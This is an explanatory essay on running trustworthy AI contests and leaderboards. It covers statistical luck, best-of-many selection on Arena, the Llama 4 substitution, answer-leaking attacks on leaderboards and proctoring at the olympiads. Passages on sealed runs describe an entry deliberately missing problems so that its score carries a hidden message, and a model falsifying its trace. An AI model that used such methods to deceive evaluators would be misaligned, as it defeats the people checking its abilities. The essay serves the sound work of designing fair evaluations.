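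First Proof (2026) reported its latest results on 14 October. ProofCouncil, an academic team's harness, solved nine of ten problems, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on its own solved seven. MerLean, another academic harness, solved four. Anthropic's Siege solved three and submitted nothing for five others, perhaps because wrong answers now carried negative marks. Humanize, built on the open-weight model Kimi K3, solved none. The grading took 30 experts. According to Harvard FAS, Mohammed Abouzaid, who conceived the project, had told an audience after the second batch that a main finding was "how hard it is to check these solutions". The next batch is due in January 2027.

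Forecasting contests ask about events that haven't happened yet, so in most cases nobody has an answer to leak. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, regularly puts new questions to language models and compares their forecasts with people's. In October 2025 its expert human forecasters were ahead of the best model, though newer models may have caught up. Entrants can still exploit forecasting contests, because a system with internet access can copy the odds from a betting market and insiders know some outcomes in advance. The organiser may also have to wait months for the answers.

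### How many problems a contest needs

New problems are expensive, so sealed sets tend to be small, and luck then has a large effect on the ranking. Suppose a system would solve a share *p* of all the problems that the organiser might have chosen. If the test has *n* of them, chosen at random, the standard error of the system's score is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

At 80% accuracy, the standard error of a score is 16 percentage points with 6 problems, 13 points with 10 and 6 points with 50. Even with the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, it is 1.8 points, which is more than the gap between the six leading models.

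The International Mathematical Olympiad has six problems, each worth seven points. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) reports that a system built on Nvidia's Nemotron models scored 30 in 2026, just above the gold-medal cut-off of 29. It got full marks on four problems and one point on each of the other two. Without those two points it would have missed gold, but it would not have seemed noticeably worse at mathematics.

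Comparing two systems takes more problems, because both scores are uncertain. Suppose one has a true accuracy of 80% and the other 82%, and each takes its own random set of *n* problems. The standard error of the difference is about √(2 × 0.16/*n*). For a two-point gap to equal two standard errors, this has to be one point, which requires

*n* = 2 × 0.16/0.01² = 3,200 problems for each entrant.

Even then, the measured gap would be less than two standard errors about half the time. For an 80% chance of reaching that threshold, the organiser would need about 6,500.

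Giving everyone the same problems helps a great deal. If a set happens to be hard, it lowers both scores, and the difference between them changes much less. Only the problems that one system solves and the other doesn't affect the comparison. Let *b* be the share that only the better system solves and *c* the share that only the other solves. The standard error of the difference is then

√((*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²)/*n*).

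If the better system alone solves 6% of problems and the other alone solves 4%, the gap is still two points, but about 1,000 problems are enough. The number needed depends on how often only one of the two systems solves a problem.

| Problems that exactly one system solves | Problems needed for a two-point gap to equal two standard errors |
|---|---|
| 20% | 2,000 |
| 10% | 1,000 |
| 4% | 400 |

These figures assume that the problems are independent. Forecasting questions often aren't, because a single election may settle 20 of them, and the organiser then learns little more from those 20 than from one. Running each system several times on every problem reduces the effect of random variation in its answers, but not the effect of luck in which problems the organiser chose.

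First Proof can therefore detect large differences but not small ones. ProofCouncil solved two more problems than GPT-6 Astra, at a cost of $1,888 compared with $36. The evidence for ProofCouncil is strongest if it solved everything Astra did and two more. Even then, if each of those two problems had been equally likely to go either way, ProofCouncil would have won both one time in four. Under the same assumption, ProofCouncil would have had only a 1 in 512 chance of winning all nine problems in its nine-to-nil lead over Humanize.

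At ten problems a batch, First Proof would need 100 batches to reach the 1,000 problems in the middle row of the table. When entrants are this close, First Proof would do better to announce a tie, even if they would rather have a winner to advertise.

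## Freezing entries and limiting attempts

Secret problems don't help much if a company can enter 27 systems and publish only the best score, which is usually partly due to luck. The organiser therefore has to control how often companies enter and which results they may withhold.

### Picking the best of many scores

Suppose a company enters 27 equally good variants of a model, and luck affects each score independently. Each variant has a 2.3% chance of scoring at least two standard errors above its true level, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9772^27, or about 46%.

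More generally, the best score is less than *x* standard errors above the true level only if all *N* scores are. The chance of that is Φ(*x*)^*N*, where Φ(*x*) is the chance for a single score under the bell curve φ. The expected height of the best score above the true level, in standard errors, is then

∫ *x* · *N* · φ(*x*) · Φ(*x*)^(*N* − 1) d*x*.

For 27 variants this comes to 2.0. By the calculation in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, an Arena rating based on *n* votes has a standard error of about 347/√*n* points, or 6.3 points after 3,000 votes.

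| Equally good variants | Expected luck in the best score (standard errors) | In Arena points, with 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 5 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 10 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 13 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 14 |

(The study itself uses the approximation √(2 ln *N*), which gives 2.6 for 27 variants. The approximation is accurate only for enormous *N* and overstates the effect of luck here by more than a quarter.) The first few extra attempts help most, so a limit on entries has to be low to make much difference.

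Real variants are rarely equally good. Suppose their true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points. Their measured ratings then have a standard deviation of √(20² + 6.3²), or 21 points, and the best of 27 should score about 42 points above the average variant. About 38 of those points reflect a true difference in rating, and the other 4 are luck. The company has found a better model, at least by Arena voters' taste. The score is nearly right if the company releases that model, but about 42 points too high if it releases an average variant under the same name.

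### Private testing on Arena

*The Leaderboard Illusion* drew on two million Arena votes from January 2024 to April 2025, covering 243 models from 42 developers. Most of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models on Arena. Arena's published data left out private tests, so between January and March 2025 the researchers collected conversations from the site and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They traced 27 private variants to Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and ten to Google. Meta had 43 in total, including those on Arena's separate leaderboard for images.

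Models can misidentify their developer. Several of Arena's own experimental systems identified themselves as ChatGPT, and the researchers had to reassign them by name. But most of the Meta variants repeatedly identified themselves as Meta's, and Arena didn't dispute the count in its reply.

To test how much a second attempt could help, the researchers secretly entered the same model twice. The two entries scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that the identical model's two scores were within each other's margin of error. That is true, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because an entrant who can choose the higher of two scores benefits from that error.

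The two sides also disagreed about how much private testing could raise a score. The researchers' simulation first showed a gain of about 100 points, and a revised version showed about 50 from 20 variants. Arena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, pointed out that the answer depended entirely on how much the researchers assumed the variants differed. Arena ran its own simulation with identical variants and found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 in the table above. So the two sides disagree little about how much luck adds. Arena doesn't count the gain from choosing a better variant as inflation, because it thinks a benchmark should help companies find their best models. This seems reasonable when the company releases the model it chose.

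Private tests also help companies in a way that collecting more votes wouldn't prevent. Arena gives companies the conversations from these tests, and users often repeat prompts. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% reappeared word for word in January. The researchers trained three copies of a small model, with none, 30% or 70% of the training examples taken from Arena. Between the none and 70% versions, the win rate against one of Meta's Llama models rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, while the score on a general knowledge test hardly changed. Arena replied that the comparisons used a fixed set of 500 prompts and a language model as judge rather than human voters. The experiment makes it likely that the data help, but it doesn't measure by how many Arena points.

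Arena also denied favouring large companies. It said that any developer could test as many variants as Arena had room for, and that it had tested nine for Cohere that year. The researchers found no academic laboratory testing variants this way. Few developers can afford to train 27 variants, even if all have the same right to test them.

The study recommended that Arena publish every score and limit each company to perhaps three private variants at a time. Arena has done neither. Under its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, companies can still test several unreleased variants, see the results privately and withdraw any they like. Arena had run more than 300 such tests by the time it had collected three million votes, according to LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact*.

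Arena has changed how it treats the score after release. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, since 18 September 2025 Arena has marked the scores of models it tested anonymously before release as "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. New votes come after the company has made its choice, so they are free of that luck. If Arena adds 3,000 of them to the 3,000 from the private test, the luck in the rating halves. Discarding the old votes would remove it at once.

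### The Llama 4 entry

In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on Arena. But according to the news report *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, Meta had entered a version it had "optimized for conversationality", which differed from the one users could get. Most readers' only hint of this was the model's full name on Arena, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental.

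Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's contests so that people could judge the answers for themselves, and added the downloadable version to the site. Arena said in a statement, reproduced in Willison (2025), that Meta's reading of the policy "did not match what we expect from model providers". The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that LeCun made his remark about fudged results in an interview with the Financial Times as he was leaving Meta. He also said that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had been "really upset and basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved", according to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*.

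Substituting one model for another is worse than picking a lucky score, because readers can't correct for a substitution. If they know that a company tried 27 variants, they can subtract a dozen points or so for luck, but after a substitution the score belongs to a model they can't use.

Arena now requires a company that wants a score for a model shortly before its public release to confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can test the released version. The company must also keep the model available for at least 30 days. These rules don't prove which model is behind an API, but they would make it hard for a company to describe another case like Llama 4 as a misunderstanding.

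### How a leaderboard leaks its answers

Repeated attempts do more damage when the leaderboard uses a fixed set of hidden answers. If a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions and the server returns the exact score, an entrant can change one answer at a time and resubmit. The score rises if the new answer is right and falls if the old one was. After about 1,000 submissions, the entrant can get a perfect score without reading any of the questions.

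Rounding the scores would hide such small changes, but Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack that survives moderate rounding:

1. Submit many sets of random answers.
2. Keep the sets that score above 50%.
3. For each question, give the answer that most of these sets gave.

Each set the entrant keeps agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the majority vote adds up these advantages. Zheng (2015), in *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, tried a version of the attack on 1,000 questions and raised the score from 50% to about 80% within 1,000 submissions. On new questions, the same method would still score 50%.

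Honest teams do a milder version of this whenever they tune their systems to a leaderboard score, which is why ImageNet limited submissions. Kaggle protects its prizes by calculating the public leaderboard from one part of the test and the final ranking from another part, on which nobody gets feedback. A standing leaderboard has no final day, so it can't use this solution without regularly retiring its test.

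### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy is to announce a new score only when it clearly beats the entrant's previous best. The organiser chooses a step size, say one percentage point, and follows the same procedure for every submission:

1. Calculate the score on the hidden answers.
2. If it beats the entrant's displayed best by more than one step, round it to the nearest step and display it as the new best.
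3. Otherwise, display the old best again.

Here is how six submissions would go:

| Submission | Actual score | Score it has to beat | Score displayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.3% | None | 70% |
| 2 | 70.8% | 71% | 70% |
| 3 | 71.2% | 71% | 71% |
| 4 | 70.1% | 72% | 71% |
| 5 | 71.9% | 72% | 71% |
| 6 | 72.4% | 72% | 72% |

The fifth submission was 1.8 points better than the fourth, but the entrant sees 71% both times and can't tell which to build on. Almost every guess in the random-guess attack also gets the same reply, so the attack fails.

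Blum and Hardt proved a limit on how much the best displayed score can differ from the true best score. Increasing the number of submissions from 100 to 10,000 raises that limit by only about a quarter. On an ordinary leaderboard, the error an attacker can produce grows with the square root of the number of submissions, so the same increase would multiply it by ten.

They also devised a version that sets the step automatically, by testing whether an improvement is larger than chance would easily explain. When they applied it to 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle contest, nobody in the top ten moved by more than two places, so honest teams would have lost little. But Zheng beat the automatic version by swapping two answers at a time. Two nearly identical submissions leave so little room for chance that even a tiny gain counts as significant, which makes a fixed step safer.

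Zheng estimates that the Ladder needs about 1,000 questions to guarantee scores accurate to within ten points, and about a million to guarantee them to within one point. These figures allow for the cleverest possible attacker, but the attacks Zheng tried did much less harm. Still, an organiser with ten problems, or even 500, would do better to give no feedback until the contest is over.

The Ladder also assumes that each entrant has one account. Someone who opens a new account for every submission gets a fresh score each time, and the Ladder then works no better than an ordinary leaderboard. With 30 accounts, as Baidu had on the ImageNet server, Zheng's limit on the error is about three times as high as with one. Blum and Hardt suggest running one Ladder for each place in the ranking, so that a submission has to clearly beat the entry already there, whoever made it.

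### Rules for entries

An organiser who wants each published score to represent one honest attempt needs five rules:

1. Entrants register before the run. They name the company, its owners and the exact version and settings of the system. For an open-weight model they also submit a hash of the weights.
2. Each organisation gets a fixed number of entries, and companies under common ownership count as one.
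3. Nobody can withdraw after registering. A crash counts as a failure, though Cruz and Aji would allow one retry after a brief fault in the infrastructure.
4. The organiser publishes every score.
5. The company releases the version that took the test, and names that version whenever it advertises the score.

The obvious way round the entry limit is to enter through subsidiaries. A company that enters once itself and once through each of three subsidiaries has four attempts, and can expect luck to raise its best score by about one standard error. Counting them all as one organisation prevents this if the organiser knows who owns them, and registration at least puts any lie about ownership on record. A company can still encourage start-ups it doesn't own to enter with its model. Banning such entries would be unfair, because many start-ups have good reasons of their own for using another company's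 model, as Poetiq did with GPT-5.2. The organiser can instead publish which model each entry uses and who paid for the computing, so that readers can see when a winner is the best of, say, twelve entries built on one model.

The ban on withdrawal also depends on these declarations. A subsidiary can't remove a bad score, but its parent can avoid mentioning it, and nobody would connect the two unless the parent's name appeared beside the score. A subsidiary could also get around the release rule by releasing the tested model where few people will find it while the parent sells a weaker one under a similar name, so advertisements have to name the version.

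Private rehearsal is mostly harmless if the problems are secret. A company can try 100 variants on its own practice problems and enter the best one, and no rule on this list prevents it. The luck that variant had in practice doesn't carry over to new problems, so its expected score in the contest is its true level. Rehearsal is a bigger concern on a voting leaderboard, because a company can hire people who vote like Arena's users and tune its model to please them. Neither limiting official entries nor publishing every score will help with that.

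A company that rehearses on a contest's real problems can disclose its results selectively. Once the problems are published, it could run its system on them ten times privately and announce only the best result, as though it had taken part. The organiser can refuse to recognise runs that weren't registered beforehand, but it can't stop the company from advertising them.

Companies have a legitimate reason to test under a code name, since they may not want rivals to know about an unreleased model. The organiser can allow this if it knows the real name and publishes it on a fixed date. If entrants can see their scores before deciding whether to reveal their names, they can in effect withdraw poor results.

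The strictest rules may also keep companies away, especially those with a reputation to lose. An organiser who can't get companies to agree to have their failures published could still publish how many variants each one tested, as *The Leaderboard Illusion* also recommended. Readers could then estimate how much of a winning score might be luck.

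## Live runs under supervision

A company can still help its system during the several hours of a contest, even if it has registered one frozen entry and first sees the problems that day. Contests for people prevent this by seating everyone in a hall and watching them. Several olympiads have tried to supervise AI systems too, though the computers are usually far from the hall. The first major dispute about whether this can work took place almost 30 years ago.

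### Kasparov and Deep Blue

In May 1997 Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, played six games in New York against Deep Blue, a computer built by IBM. An IBM employee sat opposite him, typed in his moves and played the computer's replies, while the computer stood in another room. Kasparov won the first game. In the second, instead of invading with its queen, Deep Blue made a quiet bishop move that left him with no counterplay. Chess computers of the time usually took whatever material they could, and Kasparov suspected that a strong human player had intervened. He asked for the computer's logs, but IBM didn't give them to him during the match. He lost by 3½ points to 2½. IBM later put the logs on its website, but it turned down a rematch and retired the machine.

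The arbiter could vouch for the moves and the clock, but not for what happened in the other room. Nobody has produced evidence that a human helped Deep Blue during a game, and probably nobody did. Twenty years later, after studying the games with much stronger programs, Kasparov said that his respect for the Deep Blue team had gone up. But the logs couldn't be used to prove that there had been no help, because only IBM had had access to them until they were released.

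IBM had a decent reason to withhold the machine's logs, because they showed how it judged positions and Kasparov could have used that in the next game. IBM could simply have given the arbiter a copy of the log after each game, to be kept sealed until the match was over, which would have protected both sides.

The rules also let IBM's team, which included grandmasters, adjust the program between games, so whether a piece of chess advice was cheating depended on when the team used it. An organiser who allows changes between sessions must be able to tell when each change was made, which is much harder than forbidding all changes.

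### What a proctor can see

Suppose a proctor sits in a contest hall beside a company's engineer, whose laptop is connected to a data centre. The proctor can establish when the run started, that the engineer received the problems only then, when each answer came back, and who used the keyboard. This rules out late answers and solutions typed in by the engineer. But a submission server records the times just as well, so the proctor adds little beyond watching what the engineer does at the keyboard.

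The proctor can watch the laptop, but the system runs in a data centre. The laptop doesn't show whether the system is using ten processors or ten thousand. The company can send the questions to a different model from the one named on the screen. A colleague in another building can read the problems as they arrive, work out the trick to one of them and add a hint to the system's instructions. The proctor then sees the system think for 40 minutes and solve the problem, just as it might in an honest run.

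Parallel attempts are just as invisible, and they can greatly improve a system's results. Suppose a system solves a problem one time in ten. If the company runs 20 copies at once and can recognise a correct answer, its chance of solving the problem is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%. With 50 copies it is 99.5%. The mathematician Emily Riehl, in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*, compares this to several students working separately and handing in only their best solution.

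Programming suits the method particularly well because a system can test its programs before it submits any. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2026) reports a gold-medal score at the informatics olympiad achieved this way. The team published its method, and such a system is legitimate if the rules allow it. Readers are misled, however, if they assume that a score came from one attempt at an ordinary price.

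A proctor can see more if the company brings its computer to the hall and runs it offline. The machine then limits how much computing the company can use, and nobody outside can send hints. The proctor still can't tell by looking which model is on the disk, but hardware that supports attestation can sign evidence of what it ran.

### The Mathematical Olympiad

The July 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad had no agreed rules for AI systems. Google DeepMind arranged for the olympiad's graders to mark its system's proofs. OpenAI didn't formally enter. It ran an experimental model on the problems and had three former medallists check the answers, according to Pakistan Today's *Google and OpenAI AI models reach gold level scores at math olympiad*. Both companies reported 35 points out of 42, with complete solutions to five of the six problems.

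In official IMO grading, the graders, called coordinators, first agree on a marking scheme for each problem. vEnhance (2025), who has been a coordinator, describes in *IMO 2024 and 2025* how the coordinators and the leaders of each national team then read the students' scripts separately and meet to settle the marks. The leaders argue for their students, and the coordinators try to treat everyone alike. Three former medallists grading a set of proofs can't reproduce this process, though that matters less when a proof is complete. OpenAI and Google both posted their solutions, so any mathematician could check them. Consistent marking matters more for partial solutions, like the two that lifted Nvidia's system over the gold-medal cut-off in 2026.

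The timing of the announcements was also contentious. Willison quotes Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, as saying that the company held back its result because the IMO's board had asked all AI labs to wait until independent experts had verified the scores and the students had received the recognition they deserved. Companies that cooperated were asked to publish on 28 July, according to The Express Tribune's *Google, OpenAI earn gold at high school maths contest* (2025).

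OpenAI had announced its result within hours of the closing ceremony. Its researcher Noam Brown said the company had first spoken to an IMO board member, who asked it only to wait until the ceremony was over. The two accounts are compatible if the board made the longer request only to companies that had signed up for official grading. One grader complained in *IMO 2025* (2025) that an AI company had announced its result within an hour of the students getting their medals. Employees of another company then approached graders at dinner with laptops and asked them to mark its solutions on the spot. The grader thought it misleading at best for a company to claim "official" grading when it had only consulted a few individuals, and wanted an outside arbiter to set the conditions in future.

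Even proper grading covers only the answers. Gregor Dolinar, the IMO's president, said that the organisation "cannot validate the methods", including how much computing power the companies used, whether people had helped and whether the results could be reproduced. This limit applied to both Google and OpenAI.

The 2026 olympiad, in Shanghai, seems to have been more orderly. Two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu (RedNote), announced perfect scores of 42. Companies received the problems only after the students had finished and had to answer within a time limit, according to *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest*, an Agence France-Presse report published by GMA News. Xiaohongshu said that the organisers had graded its solutions and that the rules strictly banned human intervention. But the report quotes no organiser on either company's score or on how the ban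 was enforced.

The scores are still believable. Deedy Das, an investor, gave the problems to four other systems, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and reported 42 points for each. Chen (2026) reported in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that Xiaohongshu also promised to release its model "in the near future". Outsiders could then run it, although the problems and solutions will have been public for some time.

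### The programming contests of 2025

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students, tried two kinds of supervision in Bolivia in the summer of 2025. One company ran its system on site without internet access, and staff checked the system. According to the committee minutes published by IOI (2025), others took part online, where only the "honour system" kept people from helping. Those minutes mention two online companies, while IOI's *Minutes of the Meetings 27 July 2025* (2025) mention four.

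The committee also controlled what companies could say. They had to wait a week after the start of the closing ceremony, get their wording approved and not mention other AI companies. The on-site company could say that staff had verified the absence of meaningful human interaction. The online companies had to say that nobody had verified or supervised this, though they could add that they had kept to the students' time and submission limits.

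OpenAI's system competed online and ranked sixth against 330 students, under the same five-hour limit and cap of 50 submissions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad* (2025). The article mentions the limits but omits the disclaimer. Disclaimers are weak because a medal makes a better headline and a journalist can leave the disclaimer out in good faith.

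The cap also applied only to submissions, not to every solution OpenAI generated. OpenAI used several models to generate solutions, and another model and a simple rule to choose which to submit. The IOI's server could not count the solutions that OpenAI's software rejected before submission.

Secrecy was another weak point. The organisers gave the problems to the national team leaders the evening before, to translate. When asked how to keep other people out of the translation room, officials admitted that this had often been a problem without a good solution. The procedure was designed to keep the problems from teenagers for one night. A company with millions at stake would need only one helpful contact among the delegations, though there is no sign that any company tried.

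The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), for university teams, followed in September. OpenAI solved all 12 problems, one more than the best human team, and Google solved 10. Google's system worked remotely under the organisers' guidance and started ten minutes after the students. OpenAI needed nine submissions for the hardest problem and got the other 11 right first time. Again, several models generated answers and one chose among them. Willison (2025) couldn't at first establish whether the systems could run their code. Ten days later, an OpenAI researcher confirmed that its models could run code but had no internet access. Such basic conditions should be disclosed when the results are announced.

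### The IOAI AI Models Track

The International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence (IOAI), in which school students build machine-learning systems, held a separate track for AI entrants in August 2026. The track ran alongside the student contest in Astana, Kazakhstan, but AI entrants took part remotely. IOAI's *AI Model Track* and the official rules set out the plan, though IOAI's *Rules & Format* warned that details could change before the event.

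The plan had two six-hour sessions, on 4 and 6 August, with three tasks in each. Entrants would receive the tasks at the same time as the students. Each AI system would run on the entrant's own hardware and write code to solve the tasks. Kaggle would then run every entrant's code on a standard machine with one GPU, but the plan did not limit the computing used to write the code.

A staff member could start the system only with a prompt that IOAI supplied. If the system stopped, they could restart it only with another prompt from IOAI. The system had to submit its own answers, up to 50 per task. Staff could watch its output and restart services that failed, but could not correct or improve anything.

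Nobody from IOAI would be there to check whether entrants complied. Standard prompts control what the operator is supposed to type, but the entrant writes the rest of the system's instructions. An operator who sees the system going wrong could also cause a failure deliberately, as an excuse to restart it. Entrants had to declare their costs and whether they had used the internet, private tools or several agents at once, but this information was self-reported.

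Allowing 50 attempts was generous. The system received its scores during the run, so it could tune its answers to the test. Unless the final ranking uses separate data, the best score from 50 attempts will partly reflect luck.

IOAI's main check came after the session. Over the next few weeks, entrants who wanted their scores verified had to hand over confidential traces with time-stamped inputs, outputs and tool use. By then they knew their scores and had had time to remove incriminating lines. IOAI could have detected such edits by collecting a hash of each trace as the session ended. A hash wouldn't expose a trace that a person or the model had falsified before then.

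Entrants could not withdraw, but they had 48 hours after seeing their scores to decide whether to appear under a pseudonym. A pseudonymous entry could not win a medal. A company whose system had done badly therefore lost nothing by choosing a pseudonym, and the effect was much the same as withdrawing, except that readers could still see the score on the leaderboard.

This option becomes more useful to a company with several entries. Each organisation could enter three models, at most one of which could be unavailable to the public. But IOAI split organisations with more than 500 employees, counting each unit under its own vice-president, such as the departments of Google DeepMind, as a separate organisation. A company with ten such units could therefore enter 30 models. The first in each unit would be free and the other 20 would cost €25,000 each, or €500,000 in total. If all 30 models were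 equally good, the highest-scoring one would score about two standard errors above its true level, and the company could put its name to that model alone.

Sponsors could enter two models for free instead of one. Every entrant could nominate a jury member, subject to IOAI's approval, which gave companies a voice in judging a contest they had entered.

The strongest safeguard was IOAI's rule reserving awards for open-weight and publicly accessible models whose results the jury could reproduce. If a company had secretly helped its system, the jury's own run would probably score much lower. But the company could update a model behind an API after seeing the tasks, so the jury would test a better-prepared system. To avoid this, the jury could open an ordinary customer account and run the public model itself during the session.

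Unreleased models could still get a percentile rank on the same leaderboard as the other entries. IOAI planned to mark which entries the jury had verified but to publish only percentiles, so readers wouldn't know how large the winner's margin was.

### What stricter supervision costs

The organisers of these contests could usually vouch for the answers, but only once for the absence of human help.

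| Run | Where the system ran | Who could vouch that nobody helped |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue, 1997 | Another room at the venue | IBM |
| IMO 2025 and 2026 | Companies' own computers | The companies |
| IOI 2025, on site | Contest site, without internet | IOI staff |
| IOI 2025, online | Companies' own computers | The companies |
| ICPC 2025, Google | Remotely | Mainly Google |
| IOAI 2026, as planned | Entrants' own hardware | The entrants, with later checks by the jury |

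Proctors are cheap. Two for each of ten entrants, through both of IOAI's sessions, would work 240 hours. At €100 an hour they would cost €24,000 before travel, slightly less than IOAI's fee for one additional model. But the proctors would see little if the systems ran in distant data centres. Proper supervision requires each system to run on a computer the organiser can watch. A leading closed model may need racks of specialised hardware, and few companies would willingly bring its weights to the contest venue.

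Olympiads also depend on volunteers who have other things to do. At the 2025 IOI, the dividers for the students' desks failed to arrive, and committee members helped design and build replacements the night before the first contest day. Volunteers this busy can't be expected to inspect a server as well. By February 2026 the committee had still not agreed to hold an AI contest that year, according to IOI's *Minutes of 9 February to 13 February Meetings* (2026). The committee set up a working group and discussed charging AI entrants for the extra costs.

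IOI members wanted strict supervision. In a 2025 straw poll, they favoured an AI contest by 32 votes to 1, with a strong push to hold it only on site. The scientific committee also recommended that the IOI officially accept only on-site results, a rule that would have excluded most of that year's AI entrants, including OpenAI.

Excluded companies can test themselves. OpenAI did so at the 2025 IMO and announced its result before Google, which had cooperated with the organisers and had to wait. A company that tests itself also avoids the submission limits, the independent clock and the duty to say that nobody supervised the run. An online track is therefore worth keeping, as long as its results appear in a separate table from the supervised ones.

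The organiser can also make supervision more attractive by letting supervised entrants announce their results a week before online entrants can. But it can't impose that delay on a company that never entered. First Proof can prevent outsiders from running its problems by keeping them secret until its own tests are over. An olympiad can't keep its problems secret once hundreds of students have seen them.

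## Controlling and verifying the computer that runs the entry

A proctor in a contest hall can't see what a company's distant data centre is doing. The most direct solution is for the company to give the organiser its system to run. Companies often refuse to do this with their best models, so the organiser needs other evidence of what ran.

### A sealed run

The entrant packs its system into a container, a file that holds the code, the weights and all the other software the system needs. The organiser then takes over:

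1. Record the container's hash, which fixes the entry.
2. Load the container onto a machine with set hardware and disconnect it from the internet.
3. Load the hidden problems and start the clock.
4. Stop the system at the time limit and collect its answers.
5. Score the answers and wipe the machine.

Nobody can type in a hint during such a run or switch to a larger model, and every entrant gets the same computer. The entrant also never receives the problems, so the organiser can use them again.

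A little information can still escape through the score. An entry could read the hidden problems and deliberately get some wrong, so that its score encodes a message. With 50 problems there are 51 possible scores, so each score can carry at most 5.7 bits. Over 42 submissions, that is about 240 bits, or 30 characters of text. More precise scores can carry more information per submission. *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle* (Whitehill, 2017) describes how Whitehill worked out hidden answers from the scores alone and came fourth of 848 in the first stage of a cancer-screening contest. Kaggle uses separate problems for the final ranking, which makes such tricks nearly worthless.

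### Two contests on Kaggle

The AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize (AIMO) is a series of contests for open models. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) reports that the third contest, in 2026, attracted more than 4,000 teams. Each entry had five hours on one Nvidia H100 processor to solve 50 problems and could not call outside models.

These conditions made cheating hard, but scores still depended a lot on luck. *Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026) reports that an unchanged system, submitted 21 times, scored between 34 and 42, with an average of 39.3. Some of the variation came from randomness in the model's output, and some may have come from the shared hardware.

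Nakago (2026), in *Easy to Guess, Hard to Verify*, also blames the format. Systems received the problems one at a time in random order, so they had to allocate time to each without access to the later ones. The final ranking differed greatly from the public one, and Nakago, who competed, concluded that erratic systems had an advantage over steadier ones with a better average. He estimates that if 200 teams entered an erratic system, about four would reach 45 points, a score a steady system would almost never reach. He suggests showing all the problems at the start.

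The organiser could also run each finalist's entry several times and rank the finalists by average score. Averaging five runs would cut the standard deviation of Nitarach's score from 1.7 points to about 0.8. Four extra runs for each of 20 finalists would take 400 processor-hours, or $1,200 at $3 an hour. AIMO had reserved about $1.5 million for a score of 47, which nobody reached.

ARC Prize runs its contest in a similar way. In 2026, entries had 12 hours on four small L4 processors for the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, or nine hours on one larger processor for ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player must work out. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner on ARC-AGI-2 scored 91.25%, up from 24.03% a year earlier, and that the best entry on ARC-AGI-3 scored 72.56%. The results came out on 4 December, and 8,466 teams made 98,208 submissions.

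ARC Prize also requires teams to publish their code before they receive their official scores on the private puzzles. Teams must therefore decide whether to let others inspect their work before they know whether they have won.

### Answers hidden in the entry

Cutting the network connection doesn't help if the entrant has already put the answers in the container. In 2019 a Kaggle contest asked entrants to predict how quickly pets listed on the Malaysian site PetFinder.my would be adopted. DataRobot's *The Problem with Accuracy* recounts that a team called Bestpetting won the first prize of $10,000.

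The team had collected real outcomes from the adoption site, disguised them and hidden them in an extra data file. When the program recognised a pet, it could replace its prediction with the true answer. It did this for only about one pet in ten, since a near-perfect score would have attracted attention. Another contestant discovered the trick months later while going through the code to help the site use the winning program. Kaggle disqualified the team in January 2020 for "fraudulently obtaining and obscuring test set data", in the words of Vice's *Kaggle Data Science Community Rocked by Pet Adoption Contest Cheating Scandal*.

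Kaggle could have found the trick sooner by reading the winning code before paying the prize. It could also have rerun the program on listings with new identifiers and slightly changed text. A legitimate program would have scored about the same, while a lookup table would have stopped working.

Reading the code would not reveal answers that a language model had memorised, because they would be stored among its billions of weights. Altered problems can still expose them. Štefánik and colleagues write mathematics problems as templates, so that they can change the numbers and calculate the new answers automatically. In their contest, researchers try to predict from a model's internal workings which of the problems it solved it would still solve with different numbers. Two simple methods reached 58% and 69% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. For now, an organiser that holds the container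 would do much better to run the altered problems.

AIMO now also requires reports on how winning teams trained their systems, according to Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*. These reports are useful to other researchers, but an entrant that trained on leaked problems would be unlikely to mention it.

### Contests run by governments

DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran a contest called the AI Cyber Challenge. In its 2025 final, seven teams' systems searched real open-source software for flaws that the organisers had planted, and wrote repairs. People could not intervene during the run. Together the systems found 54 of the planted flaws and repaired 43. The winner, Team Atlanta, received $4 million.

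Each team had a fixed computing budget and could spend part of it on queries to closed models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. DARPA therefore controlled the software around the models, but not the models. This was a reasonable compromise because the model companies weren't competing.

CAR-bench, a 2026 contest for in-car assistants, has the same gap. Each entrant submits a container pinned by its hash, and the organisers run it with their own scoring software. But the container is allowed to call any commercial model over the internet. The hash fixes only the entrant's code, so the model's owner could change the model between the first round on 10 July and the final on 19 July.

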